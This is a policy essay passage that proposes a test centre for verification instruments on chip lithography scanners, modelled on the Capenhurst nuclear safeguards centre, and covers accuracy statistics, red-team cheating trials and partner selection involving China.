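Nuclear inspectors have a place to try out instruments before relying on them. In August 2024, Urenco announced a centre of excellence for safeguards and non-proliferation at its Capenhurst site in England, according to the company's *Global News*. The project would reuse a retired centrifuge plant to develop and test verification technology and to train inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*. The IAEA is working on it with Urenco and the British, Dutch, German and US governments, and the article describes it as the only facility of its kind in the world.

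Urenco expected the centre to be fully operational in 2025. UGES, the intended successor to OLEM, was tested that August at an IAEA centre of excellence in the United Kingdom, which suggests that at least some of the work had begun by then. A real plant is valuable for this kind of test because uranium deposits take months to form in the pipes.

No equivalent centre exists for scanners. Staff at a test fab would first have to show that the instruments did no harm. They could process similar batches with and without them, then compare particles, defects and alignment. They would also need to cut the power, disconnect cables, update the software and repair the scanner while the instruments were running. The EDAS field trial exposed faults of this kind that laboratory tests had missed.

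Developers could test a counter's basic accuracy fairly quickly. If it recorded 3,000 known passes without missing one, they could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one in a thousand under those conditions. A scanner running at 230 wafers an hour could complete that many passes in about 13 hours. Measuring false alarms would take a longer trial. A fab that made one comparison a day for each of its 50 scanners would make 18,250 a year, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would lead to about 18 unnecessary investigations.

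The most important test would be an attempt to cheat. A team that fully understood the instruments and controlled the building would try to process hidden wafers on days unknown to the inspectors. If the inspectors detected 29 independent attempts out of 29, they could be 95 per cent confident that they would detect at least 90 per cent of similar attempts. That result would support an estimate like Baker's, but only for the kinds of cheating the team had tried, so the organisers should give the job to people with a strong incentive to succeed.

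Another team should try to extract secrets from the inspectors' data. If the host used dummy products, engineers from a competing chipmaker would be ideal, because they would know which details were commercially useful. If they could reconstruct the dose or the sequence of layers from the daily totals, the instruments would need to release less data.

An older lithography machine at a university would be enough for the first trials, such as comparing wafer counters and practising sealing cables. Rochester Institute of Technology in the United States, for example, has published an operating manual for an older ASML stepper, a simpler machine that exposes each field all at once instead of sweeping light across it. Tests of speed, contamination and hidden production would eventually require a busy production line with current DUV machines, and ASML would have to take part in any test on EUV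 machines.

Choosing the partners could be harder than finding a building. The governments behind Capenhurst are close allies, which suits a centre that develops equipment for an established international agency. If only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan tested a scanner instrument, China might suspect that it could be used to spy on its fabs or shut them down. Chinese engineers would need to examine the device, help choose the tests and take some units home to dismantle. They could do this with DUV scanners, which Chinese fabs already have, without getting access to the EUV technology that export controls are meant to protect.
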